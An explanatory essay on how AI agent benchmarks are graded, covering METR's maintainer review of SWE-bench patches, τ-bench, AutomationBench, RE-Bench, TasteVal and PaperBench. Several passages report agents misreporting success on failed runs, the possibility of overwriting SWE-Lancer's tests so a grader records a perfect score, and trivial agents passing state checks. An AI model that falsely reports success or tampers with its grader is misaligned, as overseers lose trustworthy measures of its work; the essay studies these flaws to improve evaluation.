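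The staff estimated that making a passing pull request mergeable would take a person another 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original work took. An agent that saves two thirds of the work may be quite useful, yet it scores zero on a gate that requires five things at once.

### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

The staff who judged the 2025 pull requests did not maintain the projects, and they knew an agent had written the code. METR recruited four active maintainers for the 2026 study, two from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

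The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. They gave a main reason for each rejection and estimated each patch's progress toward being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR mixed in 47 human patches, all reference fixes that the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers who wrote each patch.

In the main review, maintainers read only the patches that passed the tests, 265 from the five models. METR automatically counted failing patches as rejected. The maintainers also read 31 failing patches in side checks, for a total of 296.

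METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any. This made the review more lenient, since too few tests was the most common fault among the passing pull requests of 2025. The maintainers also had no *continuous integration*, the automatic checks a project runs on every proposed change, so METR told them the patches had passed a test-based grader.

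Each maintainer saw several attempts at the same issue, which might have made them harsher or more lenient over time. METR found no sign of either.

### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, or about 32 of the 47, although their own projects had merged every one. METR therefore treats 68% as full marks and divides each model's acceptance rate by it:

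normalized rate = raw rate / 0.68

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its normalized rate is 50%. Test scores don't need this adjustment because every reference fix passes its tests.

Averaged over the five models, the test score was 34.9 percentage points above the raw acceptance rate and 24.2 points above the normalized one, with a standard error of 2.7. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after normalizing. So the maintainers rejected about 60% of the passing patches, or a little over 40% after normalizing, which METR's summary rounds to half. LeadDev, a publication for software engineering managers, puts the share before normalizing between half and two thirds, depending on the model.

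The raw gap counts every rejection as deserved, which can't be right if the same reviewers rejected 15 patches that their projects had merged. The normalized gap rests instead on the assumption that maintainers reject 32% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept bad ones (r = 0.32 and a = 0 in the earlier notation for grader errors).

Maintainers sometimes accept bad work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to speed up software, measured 30 merged fixes and found that 9 gave no significant gain or made the program slower. If METR's reviewers accepted 10% of the unacceptable patches, the true share of acceptable work among the passing patches would be (0.39 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 50%, instead of 58%, and the normalized gap would be too small.

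Other errors would make it too large. METR points out that reviewers might have recognized some of the human patches, since they were already part of the projects. If so, reviewers probably accepted more of them than they would have in a blind review, and the correction should be bigger.

The 68% is also a rough estimate because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's standard error does not include this uncertainty. Repeating the calculation with each end of the interval gives a normalized gap of 16 to 30 points. The gap is clearly real, but reporting it as 24.2 points overstates the precision.

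### Why a human gate is noisy at its threshold

Experienced maintainers rejected a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had accepted, but many of the rejected patches were close to mergeable. The maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and they gave about 85% of them a rating of 80% or more.

Suppose a reviewer merges any patch that looks at least 90% finished, and their impression of a patch varies from day to day with a standard deviation of about five points. They will reject a patch that is actually 92% finished about a third of the time, and one that is 60% finished practically always. This noise mostly affects decisions about good patches, because they are close to the threshold. Some of the rejections may have another cause, such as standards that have risen since the project merged the patch.

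METR used the progress ratings to check its main result. It counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to mergeable. This turns the ratings into a pass/fail gate with a lower threshold than mergeability, so disagreements over the last details matter less. The raw gap between tests and maintainers fell from 34.9 points to 23.8, so on balance about 11 points of the original gap came from patches that the reviewers considered nearly ready.

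METR describes the normalized results of this check as very similar to the main ones, but dividing by the human patches' 85%, as in the arithmetic above, gives a somewhat smaller gap of about 18 points. Either way, most of the disagreement between tests and maintainers is about more than finishing touches.

### Reasons for rejection

Maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

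- *Core functionality*: the patch doesn't resolve the issue, or it has bugs.
- *Breaks other code*: the patch damages something elsewhere in the project.
- *Code quality*: the patch is verbose, say, or ignores the project's standards.

The first two are false acceptances by the tests, like those Wang, Yu and their colleagues found by running more tests. But the tests were not designed to measure code quality. METR's gap therefore reflects both wrong verdicts about behavior and a difference in what the tests and the maintainers assess. Better tests would reduce the wrong verdicts, but tests of behavior cannot show that a function is hard to read.

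A good part of the gap comes from tests passing incorrect code. According to The Decoder, many of the rejections were for fundamental functional errors. Someone reading the code can also find errors that even strengthened tests miss. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) began with 30 Django patches that had passed both the original tests and the harder ones from *SWE-ABS*. When its authors and their language models checked the labels, they reclassified three of the patches as wrong. For each one, they had a specific input that no test had tried and that the official fix handled but the patch did not.

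The mix of reasons for failure differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches. Maintainers accepted hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its attempts had moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, an improvement that a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

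These differences may affect the order of the models as well as their level. METR also estimated each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time:

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
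| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 ranks second when graded by tests but ties for last when graded by maintainers. The tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so these estimates rely heavily on extrapolation, and METR considers only the large overall difference robust. Reviewer noise probably also explains part of that difference, because METR doesn't mention normalizing in its description of the method, and a 50% success rate is hard to reach when human patches reach only 68%.

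### The weak evidence on the trend

METR also asked whether agents were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. It estimates that the normalized acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year less than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20, so it includes no difference. When the analysis includes only models that were the best available at their release, the estimate drops to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the estimate reverses, with the acceptance rate rising faster than the test score. METR calls the evidence for slower improvement weak.

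The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a bolder conclusion from the same data, that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. It left out one model at a time and predicted its acceptance rate from the others. A flat line predicted slightly better than a rising one, with an error score of 0.0100 against 0.0129.

This doesn't follow, because with five noisy points, each prediction of a slope rests on only four of them, and a flat line can easily predict better even if the true trend is upward. The result shows that the data are too thin to reveal a modest trend, which is also why METR's slowdown is unconvincing. Other evidence points toward improvement. METR's February 2026 progress report says newer models appear to speed up experienced developers, whereas early-2025 models slowed them down.

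### Why METR found so few false rejections

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection, assuming that no maintainer would merge it. It checked this assumption on the 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found one issue (3.7%) where a valid patch had failed the tests. By contrast, OpenAI's engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks they audited.

Both figures can be right, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, and were neither a random sample nor chosen for difficulty. A weak agent usually fails because its code is wrong, while a strong agent's failures are concentrated in tasks with unfair tests.

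Suppose that 16% of tasks have tests that reject every correct fix, and that these tasks are no harder than the others. An agent that writes a correct fix for 40% of tasks will fail 66.4% of them, including 6.4% where its fix was right. About one in ten of its failures is then a false rejection. An agent that writes a correct fix for 90% of tasks will fail 24.4%, including 14.4% where it was right, so 59% of its failures are false rejections. (The match with OpenAI's figure is luck, since OpenAI counted flawed tasks and not rejected patches.)

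METR's check probably also missed some good patches that the tests had wrongly failed, since its maintainers turn down about a third of good human patches. One case in 27 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. But the main result doesn't depend much on this. Even if maintainers would have merged 10% of the failing patches, their average acceptance rate would rise by only about four points before normalizing.

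### Revision, newer models and later studies

Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to review comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review, and the 47 human patches were the final versions. METR therefore does not claim that agents cannot write mergeable code, and it expects better instructions to remove many of the complaints. An agent told to follow the project's naming conventions, for example, might well fix that problem in a minute. The result applies to unrevised patches, so it matters most to anyone who takes a 60% benchmark score to mean that an agent can close 60% of a project's issues unaided.

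The study also covers only one benchmark and one scaffold, and its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Subtracting 24 points from a 2026 model's score would therefore be a mistake. METR's *Notes*, its running list of research updates, lists no follow-up as of mid-November 2026.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents the nearest successor to METR's review, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 projects helped build its 150 tasks and listed in advance the faults that would stop them from merging a patch. A patch with any of these faults, called blockers, scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score for quality. Programs and a language model grade the patches, whereas METR had maintainers review them. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should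 fail. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

Written criteria should make verdicts more consistent than asking a maintainer each time, but they also build one maintainer's taste into the grade. In one task, agents must route all of a program's warnings through a new function. Opus 4.8 did this for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. The output was identical, but the patch hit a blocker because a later change to the function could separate the lines. The criticism is fair, though another maintainer might have accepted the patch. The announcement doesn't report how often human patches clear the blockers, so readers have no figure comparable to METR's 68% for judging how strict they are.

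Real merge decisions avoid the artificial setting, but they are hard to interpret. *Merged, Not Measured* found that projects merged 41% of agents' pull requests addressing performance problems and 80% of humans'. This gap is not strong support for METR, because most of it seems to come from developers who merged their own work. People other than the author merged 39% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the humans'.

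## τ-bench and AutomationBench: pass/fail checks on the final state

A customer-service agent talks to a customer and changes records rather than writing code that someone could test or review. The company mostly needs those records to be right afterwards. In *state-based grading*, a program checks this directly by comparing the databases, mailboxes or files the agent left behind with what they should contain.

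### How τ-bench grades a conversation

In τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues built at the software company Sierra, an agent does support work for a shop or an airline. It has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database, while a second language model plays the customer. There are two checks:

1. When the conversation ends, a program compares the whole database with an expected one, which is the state that a reference solution leaves behind.
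2. If the agent had to tell the customer something specific, the program searches its messages for that text.

The agent has to pass every check that applies, and there is no partial credit.

Zhu and colleagues describe an airline task in which a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse. The expected final database is therefore identical to the starting one, and the task has no required text. An agent that cancels the flight fails. So does one that refuses the refund but issues a voucher against the policy, because the comparison covers the whole database.

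An agent that refuses will pass, no matter how rude or confusing it is. An agent that promises a refund and then does nothing will also pass, although the customer would be better off with an honest refusal.

### Passing by doing nothing

An agent that stops immediately also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues tested one, and it passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent running GPT-4o. The idle agent behaves the same way every time, so its pass^k on the airline tasks is 38% for any k. Another trivial agent replied with the entire contents of the database, which satisfied some of the text searches as well. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

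The correct result of these tasks is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so this result is no evidence that an agent can look up a booking or apply a rule.

The paper's main product is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of yes-or-no items on task validity, outcome validity and reporting. It has three items for state-based grading:

- The expected states should include every state that a successful agent could produce.
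- The grader should check parts of the state that the agent had no reason to touch, as well as the parts it had to change.
- The expected state should be complicated enough that trivial or random changes are unlikely to produce it.

τ-bench meets the first two and fails the third. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, and OSWorld, which tests them on a desktop computer, fail the second. Their graders look only at the relevant part of the state, so an agent could do the task, damage something else and still pass.

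A state check can also pass agents that failed, if it looks for a sign of success that an agent can produce without succeeding. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. In one kind of attack, the agent uses a SLEEP command to make a database pause and learns about the database's contents from the delay. The original grader searched the database log for the word SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even where it never ran. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw inflated performance by 32.5%.

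Nine of the ten benchmarks in the paper's assessment had published no score for a trivial agent of any kind.

### Corrected answer keys and newer versions

The original airline tasks had other faults. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page, warns that 24 of the 50 have known problems in their grading or wording. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves those tasks out and describes their faults. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to cancel flights that the policy did not allow it to cancel, so an agent could pass those tasks only by breaking the policy.

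The cleaned version has only 26 tasks, so the two highest accuracies on Princeton's leaderboard, 83.1% and 80.8%, differ by less than one task.

In June 2025, Sierra released τ²-bench, which has tasks that the agent and the customer must solve together. The current version, τ³-bench, followed in March 2026 and adds voice calls and a banking domain where the agent must find the rules in 698 documents. The banking tasks are still graded on the final database, for example on whether the agent froze a card or opened a dispute. At release, the best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded on about 25% of them, or 40% when given exactly the documents it needed.

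τ³-bench corrected incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous tasks and tightened the grading criteria in the older domains. Many of the corrections came from an audit by Amazon, and Anthropic contributed several. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to version 1.0.1, which fixes errors in how the banking domain grades runs where something went wrong and the agent recovered.

According to *Tau3 Bench*, a website for browsing the benchmark's data, the telecom domain has 32 generated tasks in which the agent cannot fix the customer's problem and should transfer the call. The grader checks for the transfer as well as the state, so an idle agent can't pass these tasks.

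### Objectives and guardrails in AutomationBench

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on office tasks in simulated versions of 47 apps, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. It comes from Zapier, whose software connects business apps. Unlike in τ-bench, the agent gets one request and works alone. Every task requires at least one change to the records, so an agent that does nothing cannot pass. If a task involves judgment, such as how urgent a case is, the agent has to record its decision where a program can check it.

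Instead of comparing whole databases, the grader runs a list of *assertions*, each of which is a statement about the final state. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives an example. A company has closed a deal with Meridian Corp, and the agent must mark it as won and notify the right team. The sales records contain three deals with similar names, the spreadsheets mix old exchange rates and customer tiers with new ones, and the rules for whom to notify are in an email that the agent has to find. There are six assertions:

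- The Meridian Corp deal has the status "Closed Won".
- The executive team received an email with the deal's name, its value of $156,000 and the customer's tier.
- The support escalation team received the same details.
- Three other teams (one assertion each) received no notice.

The last three stop an agent from emailing everyone in the hope of reaching the right people.

Under Zapier's official score, an agent passes only if every assertion holds. Zapier also calculates the share of assertions that hold, as a diagnostic. A simple share would give an idle agent 50% on the Meridian task, because the three teams that should receive nothing have received nothing. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model tested on AutomationBench, notes that the scoring removes credit for assertions an idle agent would satisfy.

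Artificial Analysis runs the same benchmark under the name AutomationBench-AA and sorts the assertions into two groups so that agents get no credit for those that were already true. An *objective* is something the agent must make true. A *guardrail* is true at the start, and the agent must not break it. If the agent breaks any guardrail, it scores zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it met. On the Meridian task, an idle agent breaks no guardrails but meets none of the three objectives, so it scores zero.

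A list of assertions catches only the side effects its author thought of. The six Meridian assertions, as Zapier lists them, do not check the two deals with similar names, so an agent that marked all three deals as won would pass. τ-bench compares the whole database, which would catch the mistake. However, this method needs a single correct final state, which is harder to define when an agent can word an email in many ways.

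### One task under three rules

In an invented task, a shop asks an agent to process a returned lamp. The agent has five objectives: refund the customer, put the lamp back in stock, log the return, email a confirmation and close the support ticket. One guardrail forbids sending the customer's details to anyone else.

Agent A meets all five objectives but copies the confirmation, which includes the customer's home address, to the shop's mailing list. Agent B breaks no guardrail but stops after refunding the customer, restocking the lamp and closing the ticket.

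| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Partial credit (share of objectives met) | 100% | 60% |
| Partial credit with a guardrail gate | 0% | 60% |

Partial credit ranks A above B, the guardrail gate ranks B above A, and all-or-nothing grading ties them. If A then completes a second task of the same kind perfectly and B again meets three of the five objectives, A averages 50% and B 0% under all-or-nothing grading, but A averages 50% and B 60% under the guardrail gate. So two rules that both penalize the leaked address can rank the agents differently.

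The rule also makes a large difference to real scores. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 met 73% of objectives in July but scored 48.6%. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* results page shows that by late November, Gemini 4 Neon met 94% and scored 79.3%. If the agents met about the same share of objectives in tasks with a violation as in tasks without one, Fable 5 broke a guardrail in about a third of its tasks and Neon in about a sixth. Gemini 4 Carbon met slightly more objectives than Neon but scored lower once the gate was applied.

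Zapier's strict rule gives lower scores on the same 657 tasks. The best strict scores in the six business areas range from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations. Their average, about 58%, is the most any single model could have scored overall. Neon's 79.3% is therefore higher than the share of workflows it can complete, because at least 21 points must come from tasks that it left unfinished without breaking a guardrail.

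The number of violations is even less informative on its own. Several small, old models, such as Gemma 3 27B, average 0.00 violations per task, probably because they do too little to cause any.

### Gates or partial credit

Shepard and Salimans defend the strict rule by arguing that businesses do not want partially completed workflows. This argument is most convincing when the steps depend on one another. If an agent closes a support ticket without issuing the refund, the customer may be worse off than if the agent had done nothing, because the ticket no longer appears on anyone's list. Partial credit would still reward the agent for closing the ticket.

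Guardrails need a pass/fail gate because an agent could otherwise earn the lost points back elsewhere, as with the skipped identity check in the refund example. If leaking the address only lost Agent A 30 points, it would score 70% on the first lamp task and still beat Agent B. An evaluator who thinks tidy record-keeping can't make up for a leak should use a gate instead of a penalty.

This argument applies only to guardrails that matter that much, and many in AutomationBench seem fairly minor. In one task, the agent resolves a clash between two meetings and posts a summary in a specified Slack channel. If it also posts in the company's general channel, it breaks a guardrail and gets zero from Artificial Analysis, the same as if it had rescheduled the wrong meeting. A better rule might be to give zero only for serious violations and deduct points for the rest, although someone would then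 have to decide which are serious.

Anthropic argues for partial credit on the grounds that a support agent that gets most of the way to a refund is better than one that fails at the first step. This argument matters most to developers. When AutomationBench appeared in April 2026, the best model passed only 9.9% of the tasks. An agent could have gone from meeting a fifth of the objectives in each task to meeting four fifths without improving its strict pass rate. *Occamy-1.0* reports a partial-credit score alongside the strict pass rate, its headline number, because the strict rate alone does not show most of the change between successive versions of a model in training.

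An evaluator can publish both the strict rate and the share of objectives met, since both come from the same run. They should also report how many tasks had a broken guardrail.

### Correct work that the checks reject

State checks can be as rigid as SWE-bench's narrow tests. In another AutomationBench task, the agent must create a fire drill task from an email and then notify a Slack channel. One assertion requires the message to contain "Due: 2026-02-18". The paper prints a simplified version of the request, which doesn't ask for that format or even for the date. An agent that wrote "The fire drill checklist is ready, due 18 February" would fail.

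To check that agents could solve the tasks, Shepard and Salimans gave models a sheet of hints for each one. Even small models then scored around 80–100%. This is good evidence that the tasks are possible but weaker evidence that they are fair, because a hint may give the agent information that the request should have included.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, working on a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy that led to a better solution for the customer than the expected one. The evaluation counted this as a failure. Under the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, the obvious fix is to add the new solution to the acceptable final states. But an airline might not want its agent to look for loopholes in the airline's own rules, in which case the failing grade was right. Whoever writes the policy has to decide whether this is allowed, because the grader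 can't.

Repairs to the grading and the tasks, together with a looser scaffold, raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench from 42% to 95%. If the scaffold made no difference, the faults had kept about 56% of the agent's correct work from being counted, since 42 is about 44% of 95. Some of the repairs are simple in principle. A grader can accept any number that matches the key to the precision the task asks for. Where the results are partly random, the evaluator can run the reference code several times and accept anything within the range of its results.

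Expected states can also go out of date. Some OSWorld tasks use live websites, and the grader finds the relevant part of a page by its position or label in the page's code. Zhu and colleagues found that redesigned websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section, which lowered the score of a leading open-source agent by 28 percentage points. A frozen copy of each website would have prevented this.

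Anthropic suggests that when a strong model fails a task in every one of many trials, a broken task is a more likely cause than an incapable model. For example, one Terminal-Bench task required a script but didn't specify where to save it, while the tests checked for it in one particular place.

### End state or path

Evaluators usually grade the end state because there are often several good ways to reach it. An agent might update a record once or five times, and might send its requests together or one by one. AutomationBench gives these runs the same score and reports the wasted effort separately, as a higher cost per task. A grader that required a particular sequence of steps would fail agents for doing the job differently from the person who wrote the grader.

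An agent's own account is a poor substitute for checking the final state. Shepard and Salimans found that Opus declared success in 72% of its failed runs, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%.

However, the final state doesn't show whether an agent met every requirement. It can look the same whether or not the agent read another customer's records, deleted a file and then restored it, or confirmed who was asking before issuing a refund. Anthropic's refund example therefore uses the agent's tool calls to check that it verified the customer's identity, and leaves the agent free to do everything else in its own way.

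The path also matters when an agent can tamper with the grader. Tampering of this kind produced the 100% score on SWE-Lancer that Zhu and colleagues reported. The benchmark kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach, but listing or overwriting the files didn't require the password. An agent could replace the tests with one that always passes. The grader would then record a perfect result, and only the transcript would reveal the tampering. Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach is the better solution, but reading some transcripts of successful runs is a sensible precaution even then.

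A pass/fail grade on the end state also doesn't show how an agent got there. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of workflows with up to 20 dependent steps, points out that an agent that recovered from a failed login gets the same grade as one that never had a problem. The difference matters to a developer who wants to know why other runs failed.

A carefully designed task can sometimes show in its end state whether the agent took a required step. In the fire drill task, the agent is supposed to read the company's email policy before acting, and the policy rules out drafts and superseded messages. The grader checks that the agent did not create a task from one of these forbidden emails, which an agent that skipped the policy might well do. It does not check whether the agent opened the policy. This method is imperfect because the draft contains the words "DO NOT ACTION", so an agent could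 avoid it without having read the policy. *APIFlow-Bench* has a stricter version. Its simulated service generates a unique value during the run, and the grader checks that this value reached the agent's final workspace through the required calls. The agent cannot guess the value, so it has to get it from the service.

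## RE-Bench and PaperBench: scores on a scale

A program can check whether an agent froze a bank card, because the card is either frozen or not. Research results are rarely all-or-nothing. An agent that makes a training program twice as fast has done something useful even if an expert made it three times as fast, and replicating half of a scientific paper is better than replicating none of it. A scale can record these differences, which a pass/fail gate discards.

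RE-Bench and PaperBench both grade AI research on a scale, but they build the scale differently. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research tasks, takes a measurement, such as a program's running time or a model's loss (a measure of its error), and rescales it. A score of 0.4 on a task means that the agent got 40% of the way from a poor solution to a good one. In PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents replicate published machine learning papers, and a judge's verdicts on thousands of small criteria add up to a score. A score of 40% means that the agent met criteria carrying 40% of the weight, which is a much less definite achievement than 0.4 on a RE-Bench task.

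### Rescaling a measurement

Each RE-Bench task has a starting solution, which the agent tries to improve, and a reference solution, which shows what a good result looks like. The score is

(agent's result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

Suppose the starting program takes 300 seconds and the reference program takes 100. An agent that cuts the time to 150 seconds scores (150 − 300) / (100 − 300) = 0.75. An agent that changes nothing scores 0, and one that reaches 50 seconds scores 1.25. The formula also works when higher results are better, as with accuracy.

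A pass/fail gate set at the reference would fail both a 290-second program and a 101-second one, and would pass a 50-second program and a 100-second one alike. The scale separates these results, so it can measure the progress of weak agents still below the reference and strong agents already beyond it. An agent that does nothing would score exactly 0 on this scale, whereas such an agent passed 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks.

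The price is that the score depends on choices that have nothing to do with the agent. The evaluator in the example could have measured speed (runs per hour) instead of time, or taken the logarithm of the time so that every halving counts equally:

| Agent's running time | Scored by seconds | Scored by logarithm | Scored by speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 s (starting solution) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 s | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
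| 100 s (reference solution) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 s | 1.25 | 1.63 | 2.50 |

All three columns put the results in the same order, so on a single task the choice of column affects only the size of the gaps. When scores are averaged across tasks, the choice can also change which agent ranks higher. Suppose there are two such tasks, and agent X reaches 50 seconds on one and makes no progress on the other, while agent Y reaches 150 seconds on both. Y wins by 0.75 to 0.63 if the evaluator scores seconds, but X wins by 1.25 to 0.50 if the evaluator scores speed.

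Rescaling also makes tasks look more comparable than they are. A gain of 0.1 may take an afternoon of routine tuning on one task and a new idea on another. The problem is worst when the reference is only slightly better than the starting point. If the starting loss is 2.50 and the reference loss is 2.45, an agent that reaches 2.35 scores 3.0. Averaged with four tasks on which it scored 0.5, that gives 1.0, so the agent appears to match the reference overall although it fell well short on four of the five tasks. An evaluator can prevent this by capping each score at 1, but that discards information about progress beyond the reference.

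### TasteVal and the choice of yardstick

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a later benchmark by two of PaperBench's authors, shows how much a score depends on what it is measured against. It aims to measure part of what researchers call taste, namely how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a second agent, always running Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so the model gains nothing from its own programming skill. The eight tasks include choosing training data and training a small language model, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt on each task as the expert baseline.

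Each run received two grades. The *performance multiplier* uses a formula like RE-Bench's, in which a deliberately naive solution scores 0 and the expert's result scores 1. The *compute multiplier* is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed to reach it. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the weaker run's final score and counts that run's whole budget as the time it needed.

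In the paper's example, the expert finishes with a score of 1.0 after 40 hours. The model reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. Its compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2, and its performance multiplier is 1.5.

Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest compute multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.3, so it needed less than half as much experimental computing as the best human attempts. The measured rate of progress depends heavily on which multiplier is used. The best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since. Their performance multiplier, calculated from the same runs, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration.

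Jaffe and Sherburn's definitions suggest why. Research usually brings quick gains at first and slow ones later. Suppose that an expert reaches 0.85 after 5 hours, 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that ends at 0.85 has a compute multiplier of 5/40, or 0.125. If its successor ends at 0.95, the multiplier is 20/40, or 0.5. The final result is 12% better, but the compute multiplier has quadrupled. The multiplier is the relevant measure for someone who wants to know how far AI could stretch a fixed supply of chips, while the final result matters more to someone who wants the best possible model at the end of the week. Anyone who claims that AI research ability doubles every three months should say which measure they are using.

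The "2.3 times" estimate is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because there are only eight tasks and their multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude. The authors say they trust the trend more than any one model's figure. The human baseline adds uncertainty because it uses the best result from about three people per task, so a slightly luckier or unluckier expert would change every model's score on that task.

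To limit the influence of outliers, TasteVal combines tasks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n task scores and takes the nth root. In the earlier example, with one score of 3.0 and four of 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.72, while the arithmetic mean is 1.0. The lower figure seems a fairer summary. But a geometric mean is very sensitive to low scores, and a single zero would make the whole result zero. The performance multiplier therefore counts a task as 0.01 if no run beat the naive solution. A model that matched the expert on seven tasks and failed completely on the eighth would get 0.56, or 0.42 if the failed task counted as 0.001.

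Tasks with a measurable result may also make agents look more capable than they are. On most RE-Bench tasks, agents have a function that calculates their score, and TasteVal gives them a score on practice data after each experiment. Most research problems don't provide this kind of feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop is not statistically significant. The human experts had worked with the scores, so the multiplier would probably be higher than 0.54 if they had worked without them too.

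Agents that can see their score are also tempted to treat random variation as progress. The people with the best runs first measured how much results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. TasteVal partly protects the final grade from this problem by calculating it on separate test data that the model never sees.

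### Medals and thresholds

MLE-bench, another OpenAI benchmark, converts continuous scores into medals. Its tasks are past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine learning model for a dataset. The grader compares the agent's score with those of the original human entrants and awards a bronze, silver or gold medal, or nothing. The headline figure is usually the share of attempts that win any medal.

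Medals work fairly well for comparing results measured in different units. An error of 0.12 in one competition can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 0.91 in another, but a silver medal has a similar meaning in both. An outlier can't distort the average either, since nothing counts for more than gold. But medals hide differences that don't cross a cutoff. If bronze requires an accuracy of 0.900, an agent at 0.899 and an agent at 0.550 both get no medal. The standard also depends on who entered the competition and when. Starace and colleagues point out that many of the competitions are dated and relatively simple by the standards of current research.

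A pass threshold on a continuous score needs a rule for results exactly at the threshold. METR's time horizons require a success or failure for each task. The task suite used to calculate them included RE-Bench among many other tasks, according to METR (2026). Anthropic reports that METR found several tasks in this benchmark that asked agents to reach a stated score, but whose grader passed only agents that exceeded it. Claude models lost marks for following the instructions, while models that ignored the target and kept optimizing did better.

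Suppose the instructions ask for an accuracy of 0.90, but a faulty grader requires more than 0.90. An agent that stops at 0.90 fails and one that continues to 0.93 passes, so the grader partly measures disregard for instructions. Changing the requirement to "at least 0.90" fixes the verdict, and if the evaluator kept the measured results, nobody has to run the agents again. The raw numbers still don't show that the second agent is more capable, because the first had no reason to continue. A task meant to measure the limit of an agent's ability should ask for the best result it can achieve.

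### PaperBench's tree of criteria

No single measurement captures whether someone has replicated a paper. PaperBench tests whether agents can replicate 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine learning conference. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications, and must write all the code itself without looking at the original code. Its submission must include a script that runs everything. The benchmark runs that script afterward on a fresh machine, so that the agent can't just type in the paper's results.

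The rubric for each paper is a tree. The root is the whole replication, its branches are the paper's main contributions, and these divide further until each end point, or leaf, is a criterion that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. There are 8,316 leaves altogether, of three types:

- *Code development*: the code appears to implement something correctly.
- *Execution*: a particular part of the experiment actually ran.
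- *Result match*: the outcome agrees with the paper.

A judge marks each leaf 0 or 1, and every other point in the tree gets the weighted average of the points directly below it:

score = sum of (weight × score below) / sum of weights

The score at the root is the grade for that paper, and the benchmark's headline figure is the average over all 20.

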